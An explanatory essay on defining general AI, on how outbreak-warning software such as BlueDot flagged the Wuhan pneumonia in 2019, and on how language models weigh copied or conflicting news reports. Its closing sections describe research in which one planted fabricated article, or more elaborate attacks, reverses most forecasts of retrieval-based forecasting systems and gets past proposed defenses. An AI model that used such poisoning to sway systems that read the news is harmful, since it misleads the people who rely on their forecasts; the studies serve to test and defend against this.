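# General AI that reads and acts on the news, and why some call it a larger change than a pandemic

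## What strong AI and general AI mean

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a computer system that can do most or all cognitive tasks about as well as capable people. Narrow AI does one kind of task. Software that scans the news for signs of disease is narrow. It can flag an article about an unexplained pneumonia, as it did with Wuhan in 2019, but people then have to read the article, compare it with other reports, decide how much to believe it and choose what to do. A general system would do all of that itself, and would do the same for news of a bank failure or a troop movement. Some commentators expect such a system to change the world more than a pandemic does.

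News articles, speech, images and social media posts are unstructured sources, meaning they have no fixed fields. A program can add up a column of case counts without understanding language, but to get the same count from a local newspaper it has to work out which number refers to patients, in which hospital, on which day. Present systems do this with language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model by itself only produces output for someone to read. It becomes an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, when other software acts on that output. The model writes a search query or a mouse click, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes a demonstration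 in which OpenAI's newest model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive fields. Some writers expect it to follow general AI quickly once AI can do AI research, a scenario called an "intelligence explosion". Transformative AI is defined by its effect, which is to change society roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. General AI wouldn't necessarily do this, and it would change very little if it never left the laboratory. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists three other requirements for a technology to change society at large: it has to keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to complementary inventions.

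### Searle's claim about minds

"Strong AI" is the older phrase, and it began as a claim about minds. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He distinguished it from strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could print the right answer even though the story never gives it.

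Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing he can't read and an English rulebook that matches symbols to other symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers. He gets so good at it that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running a program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

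The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument was that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does understand Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders can still say that a second, Chinese-speaking subsystem now exists inside him, but Searle thought this assumed what was in dispute.

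We can assess the consequences of AI without settling that argument, because Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Suppose that the papers going into the room are news reports and the slips coming out are orders to sell shares or close a port. The shares fall and the port closes whether or not the man understands what he reads. Whether the system is conscious would matter a great deal for what people owe it, but would have little bearing on its effects. A sceptic may expect a machine without understanding to blunder eventually. That may be right, but it is a prediction about the machine's ability, which can be tested.

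Many people now use "strong AI" as a synonym for general AI. Researchers who have tried to define general AI mostly leave out the question of whether a machine has a mind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) noted that scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. They defined general AI by what a system can do, without requiring consciousness or a robot body.

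### Three ways to test for generality

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, rate AI systems by depth, meaning how well they perform, and by breadth. The levels of depth are "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), "Competent" (at least the median of adults who have the skill), "Expert" (the 90th percentile), "Exceptional" (the 99th) and "Superhuman". Breadth is either narrow or general. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is Exceptional and narrow. To be rated general at a given level, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other things, so they rated it "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI", which no public system had then reached, came closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

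The scheme has no list of tasks, as its creators acknowledged, so nobody can say what "most" covers. It also has no level between narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five grades of breadth instead.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tasks are drawn from the theory of human abilities behind most modern IQ tests. They cover ten abilities worth ten points each, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, vision and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in something new and keep it.

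Adding up the points hides a failure of that kind, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no lasting memory would still suffer from a sort of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same worry and compares models under a range of averaging rules. The usual family of such rules, for ability scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ between 0 and 1, is

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

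When *p* = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, so a high score in one ability can make up for a low score in another. As *p* falls, the weakest ability counts for more, and as *p* approaches zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5's ten scores give 57% with the ordinary average and 0% with the geometric mean. Choosing between them is a judgment about how much one missing ability matters.

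ARC-AGI-3 tests learning and relies as little as possible on prior knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, published it in March 2026 and defines AGI as a system that can learn anything people can, just as efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, with no words, numbers or instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on the number of moves. If a good human player needed 10 moves for a level and the AI took 100, the foundation squares the ratio of 0.1 and gives the AI 1% for that level. At release the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

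The foundation says that humans can solve all the games. Ten members of the public tried each one, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. This shows that some untrained people can solve each game, but not that a typical person can.

### Brilliant at mathematics, unreliable at long tasks

Present systems don't fit these definitions neatly. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, seems to solve research-level mathematics but often fail at long office tasks. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete business workflows of many steps across several applications. It did better at operating a computer, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at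 about 40 minutes a task. The benchmarks have no common scale, so the gap between 98% and 41.4% is only a rough guide, but an employer who saw the AutomationBench score would still have a person supervise the system.

On the Levels scheme, the mathematics earns a very high narrow rating but does little for the general one. Whether Astra counts as Competent AGI depends on whether most of the tasks on the scheme's missing list are long chores. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, mathematics is worth at most ten points, and GPT-5 already had all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues would trace the trouble with long tasks to memory. Developers get around the lack of lasting memory by giving a model a very long text to work from, but they argue that this breaks down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Following an epidemic or a war through the newspapers needs that much context.

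Their definition also has a gap, because it excludes autonomous action and doesn't settle whether answering when prompted is enough, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. A system could get full marks without ever doing anything unprompted.

Skill at mathematics is a poor predictor of performance on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and still did badly at the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced much of this to the test software, and Sol seems to have scored low partly because it was forgetting its earlier work. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other compressed the record of a long session so the model could keep using it. With both enabled,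 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

### The dispute over Astra

Astra's result raised the same issue on a larger scale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long sessions. Many outlets compared the higher score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which admits that TNW had made the same comparison, gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% and 7.8%. The difference between those scores is still an enormous jump in one generation.

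Astra's higher score looks like a fair account of what it can do at these games. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing ten mental faculties against a sample of adults, recommends judging the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. The paper concedes the awkward result that intelligence then depends on equipment, as if picking up a calculator made a person cleverer. ARC Prize has good reason to distrust added software. In its early tests, a handcrafted package raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. But Astra's adapter supplies memory, with no advice about the games, and it worked across the whole semi-private set.

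It is less clear how much the games prove. Their rules are fixed, their goals are clearly defined, and the board doesn't change while the player thinks. In news, by contrast, reports contradict one another, nobody defines what counts as success, and an outbreak keeps spreading while the reader reads about it. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

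Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that he connected the new era with AI's ability to use a computer. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on September 6 that AGI had arrived. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that the researcher Gary Marcus replied the same day that Huang had offered no definition, and that OpenAI's Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage.

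OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A puzzle game can't show whether a system meets that definition. GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, would come closer, and its results would be the most relevant evidence by the company's own standard. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported on October 28 that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for Astra.

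Predictions of when AGI will arrive depend on the definition at least as much as on the evidence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models were already AGI because they could address almost any subject. Morris and colleagues cite other researchers who, in the same year, expected AI to broadly outperform people within about a decade. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to get a full score on their test within a year. The strictest of these definitions, one of those collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

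Predictions tied to a single test have also held up poorly. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games it solved. By September, Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of the levels.

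## What outbreak-warning software did with the news in 2019

BlueDot, a company in Toronto, sells disease warnings to governments, hospitals and airlines. Its software became famous for spotting the Wuhan outbreak, though the company's doctors, veterinarians and other staff did much of the work.

### How BlueDot reached its warning

BlueDot's software scanned about 100,000 articles a day in 65 languages. The University of Toronto's *U of T infectious disease expert's AI firm* describes it searching for 150 diseases and syndromes every 15 minutes. It left out social media, which the company considered too noisy.

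BlueDot's software next discarded irrelevant articles using a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories. For instance, the classifier had to distinguish an anthrax outbreak in Mongolia from a reunion of the heavy metal band Anthrax. The software then recorded the disease, place and time from each remaining article in a form other programs could use.

On December 31, 2019, BlueDot's software flagged a Chinese news report about a mysterious pneumonia in Wuhan. Pressman (2020) writes in *How A.I. is aiding the coronavirus fight* that the employees who received the flag immediately saw parallels to SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. SARS had also started as an unfamiliar pneumonia linked to an animal market in China. The company's founder, Kamran Khan, told Experience Magazine that his team reviewed the report, found it "bona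 fide and real" and sent it to clients. He told The National, in *Coronavirus*, that the team didn't know the disease would become a global outbreak.

BlueDot then used airline data to work out which cities were most at risk. This step doesn't require any reading. The more passengers fly from Wuhan to a city, the more likely one of them carries the infection. In early January, Khan and the physician Isaac Bogoch found that Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong received the most passengers from Wuhan. Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China on January 13, and Japan reported the second two days later. The method worked less well once governments restricted travel, because past journeys no longer showed where people were going. Metabiota, a rival company, added location data from millions of mobile phones for this reason.

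### HealthMap and ProMED

HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert about the Wuhan cases at 11:12 p.m. on December 30, before BlueDot did. It rated the alert's seriousness 3 out of 5. The Associated Press article *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans* reports that HealthMap's researchers took days to recognize how important the alert was.

Brownstein and Rader (2023), who work on HealthMap, say the software compares online text with a dictionary of known pathogens and places. A classifier trained on hand-tagged reports separates news of outbreaks from other material, such as scientific papers and vaccination campaigns. The software then extracts locations and case numbers and combines reports from the same area. This works better for a familiar disease than a new one, since a dictionary can contain "pneumonia" but not the name of a virus that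 has yet to be named. In *Artificial intelligence may be pandemic lifesaver... one day* (Lever and Jammot, 2020), HealthMap computer scientist Clark Freifeld said it was hard to tell whether an unidentified respiratory illness was really serious.

ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, relies on human volunteers. Its deputy editor, the New York epidemiologist Marjorie Pollack, started work on a warning roughly four hours before HealthMap's alert, after a contact emailed her a post from a Chinese internet forum. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) is timestamped 11:59 p.m., 47 minutes after HealthMap's alert.

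Most of the post is a rough machine translation of two Chinese news articles. The notice from Wuhan's health commission appears as a "red-headed document", a literal translation of the Chinese term for an official paper with a red letterhead. Pollack added her own comments. She had worked on ProMED's SARS coverage, and the online chatter reminded her of the rumors from that time. She asked whether doctors had ruled out Legionnaires' disease and whether they had tested for other viruses, and appealed for details of the patients. HealthMap's short alert included none of this material.

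### When the WHO knew

The World Health Organization (WHO) told the public about the outbreak before January 9, 2020, so BlueDot was ahead of it by less than the nine days that press accounts often give. Wired's *An AI Epidemiologist Sent the First Warnings of the Wuhan Virus* (2020) gives the dates behind that figure, with BlueDot telling its customers on December 31 and the WHO notifying the public on January 9. The table uses dates from the WHO's (2020) timeline of its own response, plus the date of the first American travel notice.

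| Event | Date | BlueDot's lead |
|---|---|---|
| WHO staff and software find reports of the outbreak | December 31 | Same day |
| WHO first mentions the outbreak on Twitter | January 4 | 4 days |
| WHO publishes its first Disease Outbreak News report | January 5 | 5 days |
| US Centers for Disease Control issues a travel notice for Wuhan | January 6 | 6 days |
| WHO reports that the cause is a new coronavirus | January 9 | 9 days |
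| WHO declares an international emergency | January 30 | 30 days |

BlueDot beat the WHO's first public statement by four days, but there is no good evidence that it knew about the outbreak before the WHO did. The news was also public that same day, when CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 31, 2019* (2019), from an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reported 27 cases and a possible link to a seafood market.

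Time zones add to the confusion over dates. HealthMap's alert went out on December 30 in Boston, when it was December 31 in both Geneva (past 5 a.m.) and Wuhan (just after noon). MIT Technology Review also dates BlueDot's alert to December 30, but most accounts, including those based on interviews with Khan, give December 31.

In its first timeline, the WHO (2020) wrote that Wuhan's health commission had reported the cases, but it later explained that its office in China had found a statement on the commission's website. On the same day, the WHO's news-scanning system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), picked up ProMED's post. So the WHO's software played a part by finding a warning that a person had edited. Marketplace's *Big data predicted coronavirus outbreak* (2020) reported that BlueDot notified the WHO too. The WHO doesn't mention this, but it doesn't claim that its timeline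 is complete.

### Which work was the machine's

The software collected, translated and classified articles, then flagged the ones that seemed important. At BlueDot, it also analyzed airline data. People judged whether a flag was genuine, explained why it was worrying, decided whom to warn and tried to persuade governments to act.

Judging the flags took a lot of work. The Logic's *Hunting for the next pandemic amid the social media din* reports that analysts at the Canadian government's own system, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, face about 3,500 items a day even after the software removes duplicates and phrases like "Bieber fever". Nita Madhav, Metabiota's chief executive, told the Associated Press that programs could also have trouble when one agency reported new cases and another reported the total so far, so a person almost always reviewed the data.

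People had also done important work before any software read about the outbreak. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the unusual patients, and someone leaked the health commission's notices. A reporter from China Business News then called the commission's hotline and confirmed that the notices were real, which turned a rumor into a news report. A system that only reads depends on people to do this kind of checking.

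### Whether an earlier flag would have helped

News-scanning software couldn't have flagged the outbreak much sooner, because the notices only leaked on December 30. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* cites a Chinese news report that one company had sequenced the virus's genome by December 26, but the result wasn't in the newspapers at the time. A system would have needed access to laboratory or hospital records to flag the outbreak four days earlier.

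Four more days of warning probably wouldn't have made much difference by themselves either, because most authorities were slow to use the warning they had. By January 1, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced plans to screen travelers. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang on January 3 for warning colleagues about the disease. China didn't confirm until January 20 that the disease spread between people, and Wuhan didn't stop outbound travel until January 23. By then an estimated 5 million people had left the city.

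The WHO's emergency committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split evenly over whether to call the outbreak an international emergency. Several members thought they had too little information. The WHO declared the emergency a week later, with 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response wrote in *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) that even then, most countries did not respond adequately.

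The panel still wanted faster warnings, since a virus can cross the world in hours. But in early January, a firm answer on whether the disease spread from person to person would have been more valuable. As late as January 14, the WHO was passing on the Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that it did. Software that read the news better might have flagged that finding as doubtful, but it would have needed patient data to disprove it. It would then have had to convince governments, many of which did little even after the WHO declared an emergency.

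### The verdicts of 2020

Early reviews of AI's role in the pandemic were mostly unfavorable. Naudé (2020), in *Artificial intelligence vs COVID-19*, concluded that AI had not yet made an impact, both because developers had no past COVID-19 outbreaks on which to train a model and because social media produced too much noisy data as the disease spread. Most forecasters therefore preferred standard epidemiological models, which calculate how infection moves through a population.

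Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from what people typed into the search engine, had already run into the noise problem when it badly overestimated the 2013 season. One cause was that Google had made health information easier to search for, so searches rose without a matching rise in illness. Metabiota's forecasts for COVID-19 were better but still rough. In late February 2020, the company predicted 127,000 cases worldwide by March 3, about 30,000 too many, though it considered this within its margin of error.

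Brookings' *A guide to healthy skepticism of artificial intelligence and coronavirus* judged that conventional diagnostic tests, telemedicine and data reporting were doing far more than AI. It also argued that a prediction rarely matters unless it lets someone intervene, and that AI was unlikely to learn to tell a manageable outbreak from a coming pandemic. HealthMap's rating of 3 out of 5 fits that last argument, but the argument is a little unfair to the software, because Khan's staff had SARS as a comparison and couldn't tell either.

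The Greek government's Eva system did better at a much narrower job. It chose which arriving travelers to test for COVID-19, grouping them by country, age, sex and time of entry and updating its estimates for each group as test results came in. Brownstein and Rader report that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infected travelers without symptoms as testing based on each country's published case figures would have. Eva had fresh, reliable data, and border staff could act on its output immediately, whereas BlueDot's clients had to work out for themselves what to do about a pneumonia in Wuhan.

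### Outbreak software since the pandemic

The WHO has since rebuilt EIOS, and launched the new version in Berlin on October 13, 2025, with the European Commission and Germany's health ministry (WHO, 2025). According to the EIOS newsletter, the new version has new data sources, added AI and an interface that is easier to use in several languages. More than 110 countries and about 30 organizations use EIOS, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. The system still depends on trained staff, and in December 2025 Argentina's health ministry sent its technical teams on a course to learn the new version.

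Those figures show that EIOS is popular, but not that it's accurate. To judge its accuracy, one would need to know its sensitivity (the share of real outbreaks it catches), how many false alarms it raises and how far ahead of official notices its alerts come. A single accuracy score can mislead. In an example from Brookings, 10% of a group is infected, and a medical test that clears every healthy person but misses 40% of the infected is still 96% accurate.

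The problem is worse with outbreaks because real ones are so rare. Suppose one of the 3,500 items on a Canadian analyst's list describes the start of an epidemic. Software that wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would produce about 35 false alarms along with the real one, and someone would have to check them all.

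## What it takes to integrate unstructured reports

Integrating reports means combining many of them into one consistent estimate of what is true and keeping it up to date. The estimate must take into account how reliable each report is and whether some reports copy others. Analysts do this by hand when they check a flagged outbreak report, and a general AI system would have to do it on any subject.

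Integrating reports is harder than searching, classifying or summarizing them. A search engine finds articles about pneumonia in Wuhan, a classifier like BlueDot's discards the irrelevant ones, and a summarizer shortens the rest. If four articles report an outbreak and a fifth quotes a hospital denying it, a summary can just mention both, but integration has to estimate how likely the outbreak is. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) treats this as harder than ordinary summarizing, because the output has to reflect the overall weight of evidence that may conflict.

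Companies were selling software to integrate unstructured reports well before today's language models. *This is how AI can help you make sense of the world*, published by the World Economic Forum, comes from Primer, a firm whose customers in 2018 included banks and intelligence agencies. In it, Primer imagines "a continuously updating, human-readable representation of the current state of the world". Its software had extracted what happened, where and when from 33,000 documents on the women's rights movement, but a list of reported events doesn't show which reports to believe.

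### From articles to claims

An article about Wuhan might say that there are 27 patients, that several worked at a seafood market and that the illness doesn't spread between people. A system has to extract these claims and check them separately, since they may come from different sources. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts the sources of each claim rather than the articles that report it. Two newspapers may take the number of patients from the same official notice but interview different doctors about the symptoms. They then count as one source for the number and two for the symptoms.

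The system also has to recognize when two reports concern the same event. Two notices of ten cases may describe the same ten patients or twenty different ones, and problems of this kind kept people reviewing Metabiota's data. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) points out that grouping articles by event isn't enough, because it puts independent confirmations together with copies. The system also has to determine whether each later report adds anything to the earlier ones.

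Researchers studied how to weigh conflicting sources long before language models, mostly for databases. *Data Fusion* (2015) gives more weight to more accurate sources and uses shared mistakes to detect copying. Two careful newspapers will agree on many facts without copying, but if both give the same wrong name for a hospital, one probably copied the other or both copied a third. Detecting copying this way requires knowing which claims are wrong, which is what the system is meant to determine. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that repeatedly estimate the truth, use it to estimate who copied whom, and use that to improve the estimate of the truth.

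Copying is common in the news. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-identical copy at another outlet. The real share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many of the copies. Of 150 matched pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were other licensed material and 8 reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches, such as shared login pages. The matching software compared runs of five words, so it caught 92% of copies edited the way newspapers edit agency stories, but none of 200 that a language model had rewritten.

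### What three reports are worth

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a belief. In its simplest form it uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new outbreak has started in some city, so the odds are 1 to 999. A newspaper then reports an unexplained pneumonia. If the report is ten times as likely with an outbreak as without one, the odds rise to 10 to 999, or a probability of about 1%.

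Two more newspapers carry the story. If all three found it out independently, each report multiplies the odds by 10. The odds become 1,000 to 999, a probability of about 50%. If all three copied one wire story, the second and third reports would have appeared whether or not the story was true, so their likelihood ratios are 1 and the probability stays at about 1%. The articles could be word for word the same in both cases, but a health ministry might send a team at 50% and wait at 1%.

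Many reports fall somewhere in between, for example when three reporters attend the same press conference and then make their own calls. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for this. If the errors of *k* sources follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ, the sources are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5. Under the same assumptions, that would put the probability of an outbreak at about 3%. Adding more reports of this kind soon stops helping, because even a thousand of them are worth slightly less than two independent ones, and the probability never gets above about 9%.

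A mistake about whether reports are copies also affects estimates on other subjects. Suppose a port has a 40% chance of closing if there is an outbreak and a 1% chance otherwise. The chance that it closes is about 20% if the three reports are independent and 1.4% if they are copies. An integrated system would use that figure to estimate shipping delays and food prices, so counting one wire story three times could distort all of these estimates.

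### Whether language models notice copies

Metales and colleagues tested four language models on 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the reports they were given. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a smaller model, went from 6% to 71%. Telling either model that the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims after three identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones, but it accepted none when told that the reports were reprints.

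Those models are fairly old, and others do better. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested heavily discounted exact repeats. Copies that don't look alike are harder to handle. Several medical papers may report on the same clinical trial, for example, and *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could recognize the shared trial and still give the papers too much combined weight.

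Telling a model to count each source only once can make a good model less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave recent models puzzles with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources. Each source supplied three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt also stated how closely the reports from one source depended on one another, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, which made them ignore useful evidence and give less accurate answers. The added error almost exactly matched the error the rule itself introduces, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the puzzles and improved slightly.

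The best current models can therefore do the calculation when someone tells them how the reports are related, but news articles rarely include that information. Metales and colleagues used software for part of this, detecting copies and showing the model only one report from each group. In a test with false claims inserted among about 15,000 real articles, this cut phi4's acceptance of copied falsehoods from around 60% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. The method can't help when several outlets report the same false story without copying one another's text.

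### How a news-reading system makes a forecast

Much of the evidence about integration comes from systems that forecast events, because events eventually show whether the estimate was good. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, gave the first full account of one that came close to the combined judgment of human forecasters. Their system answered yes-or-no questions in several steps:

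1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. For an election, it looks for campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls.
2. The software sends the queries to news services and collects the articles.
3. A cheaper model reads each title and the first 250 words, rates the article's relevance and discards the weak ones. It then summarizes the rest.
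4. GPT-4 reads the 15 most relevant summaries, lists reasons for yes and for no, weighs them and gives a probability. It also considers how often similar things have happened before.
5. The system produces six forecasts, three from GPT-4 and three from a version trained on earlier forecasts that had beaten the human crowd. It combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the effect of extreme values.

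Many such systems end with calibration, which corrects the final probability so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Halawi and colleagues found that their forecasts didn't need it. Reading the news improved the Brier score of their GPT-4 version without fine-tuning from 0.206 to 0.186. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. When retrieving articles, the system rated their relevance but didn't check whether any two had the same origin.

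*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a more recent system that decides what to look for next after each result, whereas Halawi and colleagues' system writes its queries before it reads anything. At each of up to ten steps, Murphy's model searches, opens a page or fetches data, then updates a note containing its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The system averages the answers from five separate runs. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also uses several agents, but adds a supervisor that reads their reasoning and can run more searches where they disagree. The AIA system also calibrates the result statistically. Murphy tested calibration too and found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

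Murphy also tried to make the system follow Bayes' rule explicitly. For each batch of search results, a model rated how typical the text would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and the program used the ratio of the two ratings as a likelihood ratio. This method overcounts related reports, so the program also gave every ratio the same reduced weight. The best version counted each piece of evidence at 35% of its full weight, and it still did worse than letting the language model revise its probability by judgment. In the outbreak example, three reports would count as 1.05 at that weight, which is about right if they are copies of one report but far too little if they are independent.

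A simpler limitation is that the system raises any probability below 2% to 2% when it submits an answer. This prevents some overconfident errors, but the system couldn't report the 1% in the outbreak example or the starting probability of 1 in 1,000.

Five runs that agree are weaker evidence than five independent analysts who agree, because the runs use the same model and often find the same articles, and averaging them doesn't fix this. Murphy gives an example in which averaging diluted the best reasoning. The question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. One run reached 65% after reading about the US president's order to rename the Gulf of Mexico. It then inferred from the site's web addresses and images that WorldAtlas's maps were static pictures someone would have to redraw by hand, and lowered its forecast to 28%. The other four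 runs missed this, and the average was 57%, but the name didn't appear.

### The effect of one fabricated article

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested what happens when one of the articles a forecasting model reads is false. They collected real news from 2026 in fixed, private archives and had language models write false articles, each supporting one answer to a forecasting question. They used 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets. The forecasting models included GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20.

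After reading the invented article, models reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had contradicted it and 74% of such forecasts on the prediction-market questions. Some of this was noise, since simply rerunning the stock forecasts reversed 17% of them. New articles can also be a good reason to change a forecast, but a genuine article in the same position changed only about a fifth of decisions, while the invented one changed more than half. The share reversed was lowest for sports forecasts (51%) and highest for political ones (88%).

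Searching more widely made the problem worse. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems, xAI's Grok system and the AIA Forecaster (which Stadie helped create), from their published descriptions. On the stock questions, the rebuilt systems found the invented article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a system that searched once. The archives they searched held only a few thousand passages, so the figure could differ on the open web.

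The models should have allowed for the chance that a report was forged, and a likelihood ratio shows by how much. A forger will publish the story whether or not it is true, so a forged report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a reader's beliefs. A reader who can't tell forged reports from real ones should use a ratio between 1 and that of a genuine report, depending on how common forgeries are. The models couldn't reliably tell them apart when judging each passage by itself, labeling 98% of the invented articles fabricated but also 46% of the genuine news. Both kinds of article describe events after the models' training ended, so the models had nothing to check them against. When they could compare five passages and were told that exactly one was fake, they identified it 94% of the time.

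They also failed to act on doubts they had written down. In 29% of its runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor noted that the event had only one source or was missing from other coverage, but it seldom replaced the agents' average. In another test, the models received two invented articles pointing in opposite directions, which should cancel out under Bayes' rule if they are equally strong. Although 83% of the models' explanations mentioned the conflict, none hedged on the direction.

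A user would have trouble noticing this from the system's record. Average accuracy on the stock questions hardly changed, because the invented articles happened to support the right answer about half the time. When they supported the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%.

Zhang and Stadie tried two defenses. The first asked a model to remove passages that looked fabricated. It reduced reversals from 74% to 23% but also removed a third of the genuine passages. The second divided the archive into eight parts, made a separate forecast from each and took the median, so that one article could affect only one forecast. Reversals fell from 82% to 14%. More elaborate attacks got past each defense, and the largest attack tested weakened the two defenses combined. Even with no attack, using both defenses changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% from rerunning the system. Splitting the archive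 also requires owning it, which rules out systems that search the open web.

### When more news makes forecasts worse

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that even genuine news could make a forecaster less accurate. They tested three forecasting systems built on small open models, using 500 questions whose answers were already known and an archive of 17.4 million articles. One system's Brier score worsened from 0.159 without any news to 0.250 with it, no better than always answering 50%.

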